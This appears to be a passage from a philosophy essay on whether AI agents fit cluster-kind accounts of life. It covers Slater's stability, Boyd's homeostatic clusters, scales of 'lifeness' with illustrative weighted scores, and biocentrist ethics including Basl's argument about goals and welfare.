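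The formal version covers what would happen in other circumstances as well as what does happen. Let F be a cluster of properties, and let F<sub>1</sub>, F<sub>2</sub> and so on be smaller groups taken from it. The cluster is stable if, for anything x and for many of these smaller groups:

p □→ [(F<sub>1</sub>x ⇒ Fx) ∧ (F<sub>2</sub>x ⇒ Fx) ∧ …]

Here Fx means that x has a good number of the properties in F, and ⇒ means "makes probable". The symbol □→ means that the part in brackets would still be true if p were true. The supposition p can be anything relevant to the science in question that is consistent with the laws of nature and with the links in the brackets. The links must also hold under several suppositions at once.

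A cluster's properties need to stay together only under the conditions relevant to a given science. Doctors want to know whether a heart attack would have been milder if the patient had received a drug sooner, but they do not need to know what would have happened if humans had evolved differently. A cluster can therefore be stable enough for medicine but not for evolutionary biology, and Slater accepts that some groupings may be natural kinds only for particular sciences. People still cannot create a kind just by wanting one, because whether the properties stay together under the relevant conditions is a fact about the world.

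Relying on stability has a weakness, because people may misjudge how stable a link between properties is if they don't know what produces it. For example, the link between fluent language and a living speaker held in nearly all the circumstances people considered, until language models broke it. Someone who knew that fluency depended on learning from text, not on having a body, could have seen that the link was fragile.

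### A role in scientific practice

Ferreira Ruiz and Umerez adapted Slater's idea to life in 2018. They doubted that one set of mechanisms could explain the properties of things as different as bacteria and trees. They also thought Boyd's requirement would cause trouble for astrobiologists. If researchers knew of no mechanism behind a set of properties, they could not tell whether the set was a kind with an undiscovered mechanism or not a kind at all.

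Their version keeps the family of co-occurring properties and requires a relevant degree of stability, as Slater's does. But it replaces Boyd's requirement that the kind be useful in inference with a broader one, that the kind play some role in scientific practice. Like Boyd's clusters, theirs can change over time and have unclear boundaries.

The concept of life supports some inferences. For example, Diéguez notes that a lot of oxygen in a distant planet's atmosphere would suggest that the planet has or once had life. Naturalists also debated until the mid-nineteenth century whether fungi were alive, and those who thought they were used this to explain the internal organisation of fungi. But Ferreira Ruiz and Umerez think science involves more than prediction and explanation. Biologists also use the concept of life to define roughly what they study, and researchers use it to come up with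 ideas about what to look for on other planets, or what to try to build in a laboratory or on a computer.

Soler Parra objects that Ferreira Ruiz and Umerez do not explain how the requirements of stability and scientific use fit together. If researchers' interests determine how much stability is enough, then the classification depends largely on which interests are chosen. Craver made the same complaint about mechanisms. Ferreira Ruiz and Umerez accept that there is no exact threshold. That may be reasonable for life in general, but it leaves much room for disagreement about an unfamiliar case.

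### Objections to the cluster view

Bedau objects that the cluster view accepts as a fact that life has one set of properties and not another, without explaining why. He suspects that life's hallmarks have a common explanation.

His own theory, in which continuing adaptation is the primary form of life, is meant to explain why these properties occur together. He calls the process "supple adaptation" because it keeps producing new kinds of response, whereas a thermostat always responds in the same way. If life is this process, together with the things it creates and sustains, most of Mayr's hallmarks follow. Adaptation by natural selection produces complex organisms with inherited programs and a common history. Random variation makes individuals unique and their future hard to predict. The theory can even explain the special macromolecules, as chemical accidents that became fixed early on.

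Ferreira Ruiz and Umerez reply that a theory of kinds should distinguish natural groupings from arbitrary ones, and that biologists should explain why the properties go together. The reply works better for their version than for Boyd's, which makes the cause part of the definition. But the two projects are compatible. If Bedau is right, adaptation is the reason the cluster is stable. He acknowledges that his theory could be false. It would count against the theory if evolution permanently stopped producing anything new in some ecosystems, since their organisms would plainly still be alive.

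In *The causal structure of natural kinds*, Lemeire raises a related doubt about cluster theories in general. He accepts that properties regularly occurring together can explain successful predictions, but argues that this is only part of what makes natural kinds useful.

In *How to Fix Kind Membership*, Reydon (2008) raises a different objection to Boyd's account, in which both the properties and the mechanisms can change. Researchers have to study a kind's members to find out which properties cluster, but they need to know the properties and mechanisms to pick out the members. They seem to need some other way of choosing the members first. Bedau found the same circularity in lists of life's hallmarks.

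Ferreira Ruiz and Umerez reply that only a strict definition could settle membership once and for all, and that the search for one led to the cluster view. That is fair, but it means nobody can use the cluster view to decide each new case. Researchers can at least avoid circular reasoning by starting with uncontroversial organisms, finding which properties predict which others, and checking whether the same predictions hold for something new.

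Ferreira Ruiz and Umerez argue against the objection that almost anything could be a cluster kind, even the clothes in a wardrobe, which share many properties. They reply that no science uses the contents of someone's wardrobe as a category, and that many groupings would not be stable. A view with unclear boundaries can also have clear cases, so it does not force anyone to call a football alive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, accounts based on similarity must explain which similarities matter, how much and why. For a cluster kind, one reasonable answer is that a similarity matters if it helps to predict the others.

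### What an agent's properties predict

AI agents have a stored program and respond to their surroundings. In organisms, these two properties are good evidence of several others. If an astronomer learned only that something on another planet carried a coded description of itself and avoided danger, they might expect it to take in energy, maintain its body and descend from similar things.

The table shows how such predictions turn out for agents, using the scores from the earlier sections.

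| Evidence | What it predicts in organisms | What happens in AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Stored program and response to surroundings | A metabolism that builds and maintains the body | Computers convert electricity into activity, and people build the computers |
| Stored program and response to surroundings | Repair of worn parts | Software restores the working text, and technicians replace hardware |
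| Stored program and response to surroundings | A lineage that reproduces itself | People and computers copy the weights, and developers train new versions |
| A metabolism that builds the body | A stored program and response to surroundings | No agent has such a metabolism, so agents do not test this prediction |

The first three predictions fail for agents, or hold only if we count a great deal of outside help. The last prediction is unaffected. Agents show only that the link Abbott and Persson found between metabolism and response does not hold equally well in the other direction.

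Even before AI agents, some machines had a few of the properties associated with life but lacked others. An ordinary computer has a stored program and responds to key presses, but it doesn't build its own circuits. *The dialectic of life* (2012) notes that some proposed criteria of life tend to cluster while others do not, and it puts metabolism, growth and reproduction in one group and stimulus response in another. Agents fit that division, since they respond to their surroundings very well but lack most of the properties in the first group.

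Despite these failures, the properties still cluster in organisms. Slater requires only that many of the smaller groups predict the rest, and he allows exceptions. A microbiologist who studies pond water will never mistake an AI agent for a bacterium, so the usual inferences remain safe. They are less safe for someone looking for alien life, who might find a machine instead of the organisms that built it. In that case, chemistry would be a better guide than intelligent-looking responses.

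### What keeps an agent's properties together

Some of an agent's properties depend on one another. Its weights determine how it responds, and its responses get worse if its harness stops tidying its working text. But engineers designed these connections, and they do not extend to the agent's energy supply or hardware. An agent can solve a difficult problem without securing any electricity for itself, and a company can improve the agent's memory without making it better able to repair a server. In a cell, by contrast, a better way of finding food directly supports repair and reproduction.

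Agents that earn money are the most promising exception. If an agent's work pays for its computing, its responses help maintain its energy supply, which lets it keep responding. Boyd's account requires this sort of loop. Existing examples are incomplete, because the company behind iLands was covering much of the cost and the OpenLife agents survived on a daily income from the researchers. The loop also ends with a payment to a hosting company, whose staff and suppliers still do all the physical work.

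A second loop runs through users, who pay for models that respond well. The money buys more servers, more copies and new versions, so the loop connects an agent's abilities with its energy, maintenance and reproduction. The process is causal and doesn't depend on any one engineer's plan. But it is far from automatic, because the company could spend the revenue from a popular model on a completely new one that inherits none of its weights.

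The role of people does not in itself rule out a homeostatic cluster, because Boyd's mechanisms can lie outside the organism, as selection pressures do. But farmers who grow wheat rely on a cluster that already exists in the plant, whereas for AI agents, people and other machines supply the connections between the properties as well as the raw materials.

Agents might form a cluster kind of their own. Suppose a security researcher finds an unfamiliar system that obeys instructions hidden in a web page and gives different answers to the same question. The researcher could reasonably guess that it contains a language model, that its weights stay fixed while it works and that it runs on graphics processors. Some of its properties predict the others, as Slater's test requires. But this cluster is much less stable than the one in cells, which has lasted for billions of years. Engineers could break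 it up within a few years by changing how models learn or what hardware they use.

It is less clear whether AI agents are alive under Bedau's theory, which counts something as alive if it is a supplely adapting system or if such a system explains it "in the right way". Bedau is willing to call human economies and intellectual life alive if they adapt supplely. AI agents are products of both, so they might be alive derivatively, as a liver cell is. But Bedau excludes some things that living things make and maintain, including cars and beavers' dams, and he leaves the details of "the right way" to future research. For now, agents look more like the cars and dams, which also exist because a living system made them for its own purposes.

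### Viruses and financial markets

Ferreira Ruiz and Umerez contrast viruses with financial markets to show how a thing can belong to biology without being a clear case of life. Biologists study the genes, classification, evolution and ecology of viruses as part of their own subject, whether or not they call viruses alive. Economists can borrow ideas from biology, for instance by describing a market as a complex adaptive system, but they do so for convenience.

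Biologists have good reasons for the difference. A virus has genes written in the same code as its host's, and it copies itself using the host's enzymes. Explaining how a virus works therefore requires explaining how cells work. Some viruses also develop a little on their own. One that infects the microbe *Acidianus* grows two tails after leaving the cell. Viruses lack several properties of the cluster, but they are closely connected to things that have them all.

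AI agents have a weaker connection to biology than viruses do, since their designers can explain how they work without mentioning a cell. Researchers do apply ideas from biology to AI models. Laufer and Ritch, for example, trace families of models, and this is more than a metaphor because a fine-tuned model inherits its parent's weights. But using biology's methods to study AI models doesn't make them part of biology. Historians use similar family trees to trace which medieval manuscripts scribes copied from which, and manuscripts are not part of biology either. Hintze's tiny replicators are closer to viruses because natural selection acts on them, but they are experimental models, not working agents.

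The contrast is only a guide, because it depends on how scientists currently divide their work. Bedau would not accept it as a reason to deny that markets are alive. Researchers in artificial life also treat programs as part of a wider study of living systems, and biology departments might one day do the same.

### Leaving agents out or revising the cluster

One conclusion is that AI agents fall outside the kind. They have several properties in the cluster, but in agents these don't predict the others, and they occur together for different reasons than in organisms. Counting agents as alive would also make the concept less useful. A scientist who hears that something is alive can infer that it or its relatives metabolise, grow and reproduce. If "alive" also covered AI agents, the scientist would first have to ask what sort of living thing it was.

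Defenders of agents can answer that a cluster is meant to be open to revision, and that some of its properties may be accidents of Earth's history. Such properties are easier to drop on a cluster view because they were never necessary conditions. Ferreira Ruiz and Umerez count this openness among the view's advantages and mention artificial life as a field that benefits from it.

Some experts already define life in ways that put less weight on metabolism. When Bender and colleagues sorted the definitions they had collected, one group described life as a complex, self-replicating system that manages information coded in a physical material. Bender and colleagues named another group "Informational Emergence". AI agents would fit such definitions better than they fit most others, although the self-replication requirement would still be a difficulty.

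The cluster can be revised, but a version that includes both organisms and AI agents should help researchers explain or predict something that the two separate groups don't. When chemists learned that diamond and graphite were both carbon, for example, the new grouping explained why both produce the same gas when they burn. But the four properties that agents have most clearly are ones that a self-driving car arguably has too. A cluster broad enough to include agents on this basis would also include many other machines, and would support few predictions about any of them.

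On present evidence, it is therefore better to leave agents outside the kind than to revise the kind to include them. Slater's and Boyd's accounts both support this, for different reasons, and Ferreira Ruiz and Umerez's account does too, as long as biologists have no use for a category that includes agents. This conclusion depends on how people build agents now, not on their being artificial. Diéguez considers a robot that regulates the state of its own components and builds other robots like itself. He suspects that few people would stretch the concept of life to include it, but he does not rule out that the concept might change if such a robot existed. The robot's abilities would support one another in a way that current agents' abilities do not, because a fault in its self-regulation would also threaten its ability to build more robots.

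## Whether a cluster view makes life a matter of degree

On a cluster view, a thing can be alive without having all of the properties in the cluster. This implies that the boundary of life is vague, meaning that no exact set of properties separates living things from everything else. It also allows for borderline cases, which are neither clearly alive nor clearly lifeless. It doesn't imply that a thing with half of the properties is half alive, because saying that some things are more alive than others also requires a way of ranking them.

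### Vague boundaries and degrees

"Heap" has a vague boundary but provides no useful ranking. Nobody can say exactly how many grains of sand make a heap, and a pile of twenty might be a borderline case. Yet a pile of two million grains is not more of a heap than a pile of one million. "Tall" also has a vague boundary, but people can be ranked by height.

A boundary can be vague even when no borderline cases exist. If viruses and the other things biologists argue about disappeared, everything left might be clearly alive or clearly lifeless. Biologists still couldn't say exactly how many properties an organism could lose before it stopped being alive. The cluster view itself therefore makes the boundary vague, but whether there are borderline cases also depends on what exists.

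Malaterre and Chartier argue that life comes in degrees, but they acknowledge that viruses and similar things might instead belong to neither the living nor the nonliving, or form a third category of their own. Their main aim is to reject the assumption that everything is either alive or not alive. Any of these three views would be enough for that, but only the first makes life a matter of degree.

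### Ranking by inclusion

The most cautious way to rank two things is by inclusion, because it doesn't require deciding which properties matter most. A ranks above B if A has all of B's properties and at least one more. If scores can be partial, A must score at least as high as B on every property and higher on at least one.

The next table gives illustrative marks for six properties. A thing gets 1 if it has the property itself, 0.5 if it relies on outside support, and 0 if it lacks the property. These marks are simpler than the earlier ones and stricter in places. For example, metabolism has to be the thing's own, and only evolution by natural selection counts.

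| Property | Bacterium | Mule | Virus | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metabolism | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Boundary | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Program | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Response | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Reproduction | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Evolution | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The bacterium ranks above the other three. The virus does better than the agent on boundary and evolution, but the agent does better on response, so neither ranks above the other.

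That is different from being equal. If two people are the same height and one grows a centimetre, that person is then taller. But if engineers raised the agent's boundary score from 0.5 to 0.6, the agent still would not rank above the virus, because the virus would remain ahead on evolution.

The mule can't be ranked against the virus or the agent, because they reproduce with help and it doesn't reproduce at all. It does rank below the bacterium. Hardly anyone thinks a mule is less alive than a bacterium, so even this cautious method only shows which thing has more of the listed properties.

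Farmer and Belin used something like inclusion when they judged computer viruses to be less fully alive than biological ones, which are more stable and evolve without human help. They also considered life a "continuum property" of patterns of organisation, placed viruses midway between living and non-living systems, and thought the "proto-organisms" in some theories of life's origin would be partially alive. Inclusion can't show that something is midway, because it ranks things without measuring how far apart they are.

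### Adding weights

A weighted score gives every pair of things an order and a distance. Each property has a mark *m* and a weight *w*, which here means its importance and has nothing to do with the weights of an AI model:

Score = (w<sub>1</sub>m<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>m<sub>2</sub> + … + w<sub>6</sub>m<sub>6</sub>) ÷ (w<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub> + … + w<sub>6</sub>)

With equal weights, the virus scores 3.5 ÷ 6, or 0.58, and the agent scores 3 ÷ 6, or 0.50. If response counts twice, the virus falls to 3.5 ÷ 7, or 0.50, and the agent rises to 4 ÷ 7, or 0.57.

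| Weights | Bacterium | Mule | Virus | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Response counts twice | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Evolution counts twice | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.43 |

The agent scores higher than the virus if response counts more than one and a half times as much as each of the other properties. If evolution counts twice as much as the others, the virus comes out more alive than the mule. Even under equal weights, the agent would tie with the virus at 0.58 if it got 0.5 for evolution because developers revise its model.

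In any weighted score of this kind, if one thing has every property another has and at least one more, it scores higher whatever the weights are, as long as they are all positive. If each has a property the other lacks, either can score higher, depending on the weights. The weights affect the order only in this second case, and someone has to justify them.

Abbott and Persson think a definition based on overall similarity could weight some criteria more than others, using their measurements of how well each criterion fits the usual classification. But the best criteria changed with how they classed viruses and other doubtful cases. When they classed these as non-living, feeding and homeostasis fit best. When they classed them as living, the best fits were genes, chromosomes and autocatalytic cycles (sets of reactions that make more of their own ingredients). Only movement, enzymes and autocatalytic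 cycles were in the top five ranks both times. Using these weights to decide whether viruses are alive would therefore be circular, because the weights depend on how viruses are classed.

The cluster view also suggests giving more weight to properties that predict the others. Metabolism would then count for a lot, and response would count for less now that AI agents have it without the rest. This is more principled than equal weights, but it measures how useful a property is as evidence of life, which can differ from how large a part of life it is, just as a fever can be excellent evidence of an infection but only a small part of it.

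### A scale from 30,000 articles

Malaterre and Chartier tried to avoid choosing properties by intuition. They used software to analyze 30,622 articles from 54 journals, mostly from 2007 to 2012. The software found words that tended to appear in the same paragraphs and sorted them into 200 topics. They then named the topics, grouped them into 11 categories and set aside three of the categories, which concerned research methods and applications. The remaining eight became the dimensions of what they call "lifeness".

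To compare the seven things with each dimension, the software represents each word as a long row of numbers, or vector, that records which other words it appears with. It compares two vectors *a* and *b* by the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (|a| |b|)

A higher cosine means that two words appear alongside more similar words. Malaterre and Chartier set the result for bacteria at 1 on every dimension. They chose bacteria as their example of something clearly alive and adenine, a small molecule found in DNA, as their example of something clearly lifeless.

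To get a single number, they calculated each thing's distance from bacteria across all eight dimensions, with equal weights. If x<sub>1</sub> to x<sub>8</sub> are its results, the distance is:

d = √[(x<sub>1</sub> − 1)<sup>2</sup> + (x<sub>2</sub> − 1)<sup>2</sup> + … + (x<sub>8</sub> − 1)<sup>2</sup>]

With the distances rescaled so that bacteria scored 1 and adenine 0, viruses scored roughly halfway between them, which seems to support Farmer and Belin.

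But archaea also scored roughly halfway. Archaea are single-celled organisms that metabolise, grow and divide, and biologists do not doubt that they are alive. Malaterre and Chartier suggest that archaea may do fewer things than bacteria, or that biologists may have studied them less. If the second explanation is right, archaea would be rated more alive as biologists published more about them.

Phages scored lower than viruses, even though phages are viruses that infect bacteria. Adenine has no metabolism, but it had some association with metabolism because it takes part in metabolic reactions. The method only records that words occur together, so it cannot distinguish having a metabolism from taking part in one.

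Another problem with the distance formula is that doing better than bacteria lowers the overall score. A plain distance counts any difference from bacteria, so a result of 1.2 is as far from the bacterial value of 1 as a result of 0.8. Malaterre and Chartier interpret viruses' stronger links with humans, animals and plants as a way in which viruses are more alive than bacteria, but the formula lowers viruses' score for these links.

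Each thing's profile is more informative than the single number. *Is Life Binary or Gradual?* (Malaterre, 2024) uses boundaries to illustrate how one function can come in degrees. Mineral pores can hold chemicals together but are immobile and cannot control what enters. A bubble of fatty acids is flexible but fragile, and added molecules can make it sturdier. The membranes of modern microbes also pump chemicals in and out. These boundaries are much easier to rank than whole organisms because each one does roughly the same job better than the one before.

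Malaterre concludes that a thing's degree of lifeness is objective, even if people draw the line between life and non-life in different places for different purposes. This is plausible for a single function, such as how well a membrane keeps chemicals in, but harder to accept for the average across functions, which also depends on the weight given to each one.

A rival scale, which Bedau proposed in 2011 for simple laboratory-made cells, fits the cluster view better in one respect. As Malaterre and Chartier describe it, the scale concerns three functions: containment, metabolism and a program. Each function can affect the other two and regulate itself, which makes nine possible connections. The scale runs from zero, for a thing with one function and no connections, to fully alive, for a thing with all three functions and all nine connections.

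This scale measures whether the functions support one another, which a count of properties misses. A present AI agent would score low on it, because its program doesn't build its hardware or its sandbox. Malaterre and Chartier object that the scale treats each function as either present or absent, so it doesn't measure how well a thing performs that function. They also doubt that life depends on just these three functions. A better scale might measure both the functions and the connections between them, but it would still need weights to combine the two.

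### What experts' definitions imply

Bender and colleagues found that 54% of the 68 definitions they collected (about 37) treated life as continuous rather than as a yes-or-no property. One respondent, Lane, wrote that drawing a line across a continuum is always arbitrary.

The figure is weak evidence about scientists in general because the respondents were hand-picked. Of the 68 respondents, 41 worked in the United States. Two of the definitions came from the paper's own authors. Leaving those two out would change the percentage very little, but choosing different experts might change it a lot.

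The respondents only defined life, and Bender and colleagues then judged whether each definition implied that life comes in degrees. Someone who wrote that life is a self-sustaining process may have had no firm opinion about whether a process can be partly self-sustaining.

For the paper's larger argument, three language models rated how far each pair of definitions agreed, from −1 for complete opposition to 1 for complete agreement. Software then mapped the definitions, placing similar ones close together, and sorted them into eight groups. The groups shaded into one another, and the three models agreed on whether to group a pair together only 53.7% of the time. Bender and colleagues conclude that life is better understood as a continuous landscape than as a set of separate categories.

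A continuous range of definitions doesn't show that life is continuous. If every expert drew a sharp line, but each in a slightly different place, their definitions would still form a smooth range. Bender and colleagues suggest that language models might sit on the map between definitions based on cognition and definitions based on self-replicating information. That position helps identify which definitions suit language models best, but it doesn't measure how alive they are.

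### Grouping things by resemblance

Abbott and Persson compared things rather than definitions. Their approach comes from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who pointed out that games share no single feature but resemble one another in overlapping ways, like members of a family. They propose treating life the same way instead of using rule-like definitions. This is close to a cluster view, but it leaves open whether life is a natural kind.

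Software compared the yes-or-no marks of the 32 things and grouped the most similar ones, then joined those groups into larger ones. This produced two main branches. One contained organisms, red blood cells, sperm and plastids (the parts of plant cells that include chloroplasts), and the other contained viruses, snowflakes, clay crystals and prions.

In a second analysis, Abbott and Persson looked for the patterns that explained most of the differences. The strongest pattern was roughly how many criteria a thing met, and it accounted for 55% of the variation. This is the study's best evidence for a single scale of life. But it leaves 45% unexplained, because things that meet a similar number of criteria can meet different ones. The next pattern accounted for 14%. They found it hard to interpret, but suggest that it may separate reproduction and evolution from metabolism and homeostasis, which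 is how viruses and mules differ.

A third analysis used all the criteria to sort the 32 things into living and non-living. When the doubtful cases counted as living, it sorted only 14 correctly, or 44%, while answering "living" every time would have been right for 24. When the doubtful cases counted as non-living, feeding and homeostasis alone were enough to sort everything correctly.

Abbott and Persson did not calculate an overall score or assess any AI system, and they leave open whether life comes in degrees. They ask whether more categories than "living" and "non-living" would be useful, and what would happen if the comparison included hypothetical new forms of life. Their results support a cluster with doubtful cases more clearly than a scale from 0 to 1.

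### The case for a sharp threshold

Most people treat life as a yes-or-no matter, and they usually have no trouble telling living things like rabbits from non-living things like rocks. Doctors, vets and ecologists rely on similar judgements every day. A few strange cases might only show that people have not yet found the right dividing line, as chemists once lacked the right test for gold.

The gaps between known cases leave room for a sharp line between living and nonliving things. Malaterre considers the objection that biologists know of relatively few things between simple molecules and ordinary bacteria, so a major threshold could lie undiscovered in that range. Abbott and Persson's results fit this idea because they show two separate branches, but they chose which cases to include, and a different selection might have filled the gap.

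Malaterre replies that discoveries keep filling gaps of this kind. Biologists have found giant viruses with more genetic material than some bacteria, and insect-dwelling bacteria that have lost so many genes that some researchers question whether they are fully alive. Other researchers remove genes from bacteria to find the smallest number they can live with, or build bubbles of fatty molecules that grow and divide. A defender of the threshold can always move it into one of the remaining gaps, but further discoveries could fill that one too. This doesn't prove that there is no threshold, but Malaterre concludes that if one exists, it must lie at a finer level of detail than people normally assume.

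Physics gives a better reason to expect a sharp boundary. Water warms gradually but boils at a particular temperature. Replication has a similar threshold, where a slight improvement in copying allows a population that would have died out to spread instead. If each molecule leaves 0.9 surviving copies on average, 1,000 molecules will dwindle to about 350 after ten generations. If each leaves 1.1, they will grow to about 2,600.

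The same could happen when properties begin to support one another. A primitive cell can last and grow if its chemistry repairs the membrane slightly faster than it leaks, but will fall apart if repair is slightly slower. Boyd's version of the cluster view requires a mechanism that holds the properties together, so this threshold would be a natural place to draw the line between living and nonliving things. Agents that pay for their own computing have a threshold too, since one that earns slightly less than it spends will eventually stop.

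But a system might cross several thresholds at different times. For example, it might copy itself reliably before it could repair its own membrane. The physics wouldn't determine which threshold was the start of life, so someone would have to decide.

A sudden origin of life would not show that everything today is either alive or not. Malaterre and Chartier point out that life could have begun with a sudden leap, and viruses could have appeared afterwards. It could also have begun in small steps, with all the intermediate stages now gone.

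Bedau allows for degrees but also draws a sharper division. He regards evolving populations as the primary form of life, and they can produce new kinds of adaptation to different degrees. Any cut-off would be arbitrary, whether researchers set it just above zero or above 17.

Individual organisms, by contrast, usually either have the right connection to such a population or don't. Bedau can therefore accept the common-sense view that a flea is no less alive than a cow. In the familiar borderline cases, the connection is unusual. A virus depends on other organisms to reproduce, while a dormant spore or frozen sperm has lost contact with the evolving population and may regain it later. This explains why these cases are hard to classify without implying that a spore is only partly alive.

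People may also need a line between living and nonliving things for practical reasons, even if nature doesn't provide one. Malaterre compares scientists who look for traces of life on other planets with those who try to make it in a laboratory. The first group mainly wants to avoid announcing life where there is none, so it looks for strong signs, such as gases that only a sophisticated metabolism could produce. The second mainly wants to avoid overlooking a very simple form of life. Both groups can use a sharp definition, but have good reasons to use different ones.

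### What a partial score would mean for ethics

Degrees of life cause trouble for biocentrism, the view that people have moral duties to all living things, including those that feel nothing. *The Ethics of Respect for Nature* (Taylor, 1981) set out a theory of this kind. *Extract 1* (2011), a teaching text, explains that Taylor regarded every animal, plant and microbe as a "teleological-center-of-life", meaning that its activities are directed towards its own good, which other beings can promote or damage. In Taylor's theory, all such individuals have equal inherent worth. The outline *Paul Taylor's "Respect for Nature" (i.e., Living Beings)* adds that this worth belongs to individual organisms, not to species or ecosystems.

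If an AI agent is partly alive, a biocentrist could set a threshold and give full moral standing to everything above it and none to anything below. This keeps Taylor's idea of equal worth, but the result can depend on the choice of weights. With a threshold of 0.55 on the illustrative scale, equal weights give standing to the virus and not to the agent. Counting response twice reverses this.

A somewhat arbitrary threshold for life could be useful, as a legal voting age is, because it would give people a clear rule. But Taylor's theory is supposed to explain why organisms deserve respect, and a threshold chosen for convenience can't explain why something just above it has a good of its own and something just below it doesn't.

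Alternatively, standing could be proportional to the score. Small changes in the weights would then change standing only slightly. But with equal weights, the mule scores 0.67 and the bacterium scores 1, so a mule would matter less than a bacterium. A biocentrist could avoid this by giving full standing to everything that is clearly alive and partial standing only to borderline cases. The mule would then have full standing, but people would have to decide what is clearly alive without using the score.

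The score also isn't a probability, so a score of 0.50 doesn't mean that an agent has a 50% chance of being alive or of having full moral standing. Someone who is unsure whether an agent can be harmed may have reason to be careful with it, but that uncertainty could be large or small whatever the agent scores.

Taylor argues that organisms deserve respect because they have a good of their own, and that they have one because they are goal-directed. A biocentrist could therefore ignore an agent's score on the list and ask only whether the agent is goal-directed.

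The philosopher John Basl argues that this leads to a conclusion biocentrists don't want. Dunnington explains the argument in a review of Basl's 2019 book, *The Death of the Ethic of Life*. A weed has no feelings or desires, so if weed killer is bad for it, something else must explain why. Basl thinks the only good explanation is that selection gave the weed goals. A heart, for example, pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but its purpose is to pump, because pumping is the reason hearts exist. In the same way, natural selection gave weeds the goals of surviving and reproducing, and weed killer frustrates those goals.

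However, people also select the features of corkscrews and computers for a purpose. By the same reasoning, these things have goals and can be better or worse off. Biocentrists might answer that only natural selection counts. Basl replies that deliberate design makes a purpose more obvious. Biocentrists would still think plants had goals if God had designed them.

Biocentrists must therefore accept either that plants have no welfare or that corkscrews have one too. If corkscrews have a welfare, and welfare is enough for moral standing, as biocentrists usually assume, then people have duties to corkscrews. Basl accepts that both plants and corkscrews have a welfare, but concludes that welfare alone doesn't give anything moral standing.

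On this account of goals, an AI agent has a welfare, because developers train its model to favour some responses over others. Its welfare doesn't depend on whether it is 50% or 57% alive. But that welfare may be very limited. If training selected the agent to complete users' tasks, a missing file could be bad for it, while being shut down after finishing might not be.

Dunnington describes several ways biocentrists could reply. They could explain goals without appealing to selection, find another difference between organisms and artefacts, or base moral standing on something other than welfare. Those who believe in God could say that only divine selection gives things a welfare.

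Self-maintenance is one candidate for the missing difference. A weed maintains itself, a corkscrew doesn't, and present AI agents depend on people and other machines for most of their upkeep. But a candle flame also helps to maintain itself. A biocentrist could exclude the flame by also requiring a stored program, but that would bring back a short list of properties. The biocentrist would then have to explain why having them together matters morally when having only one does not.
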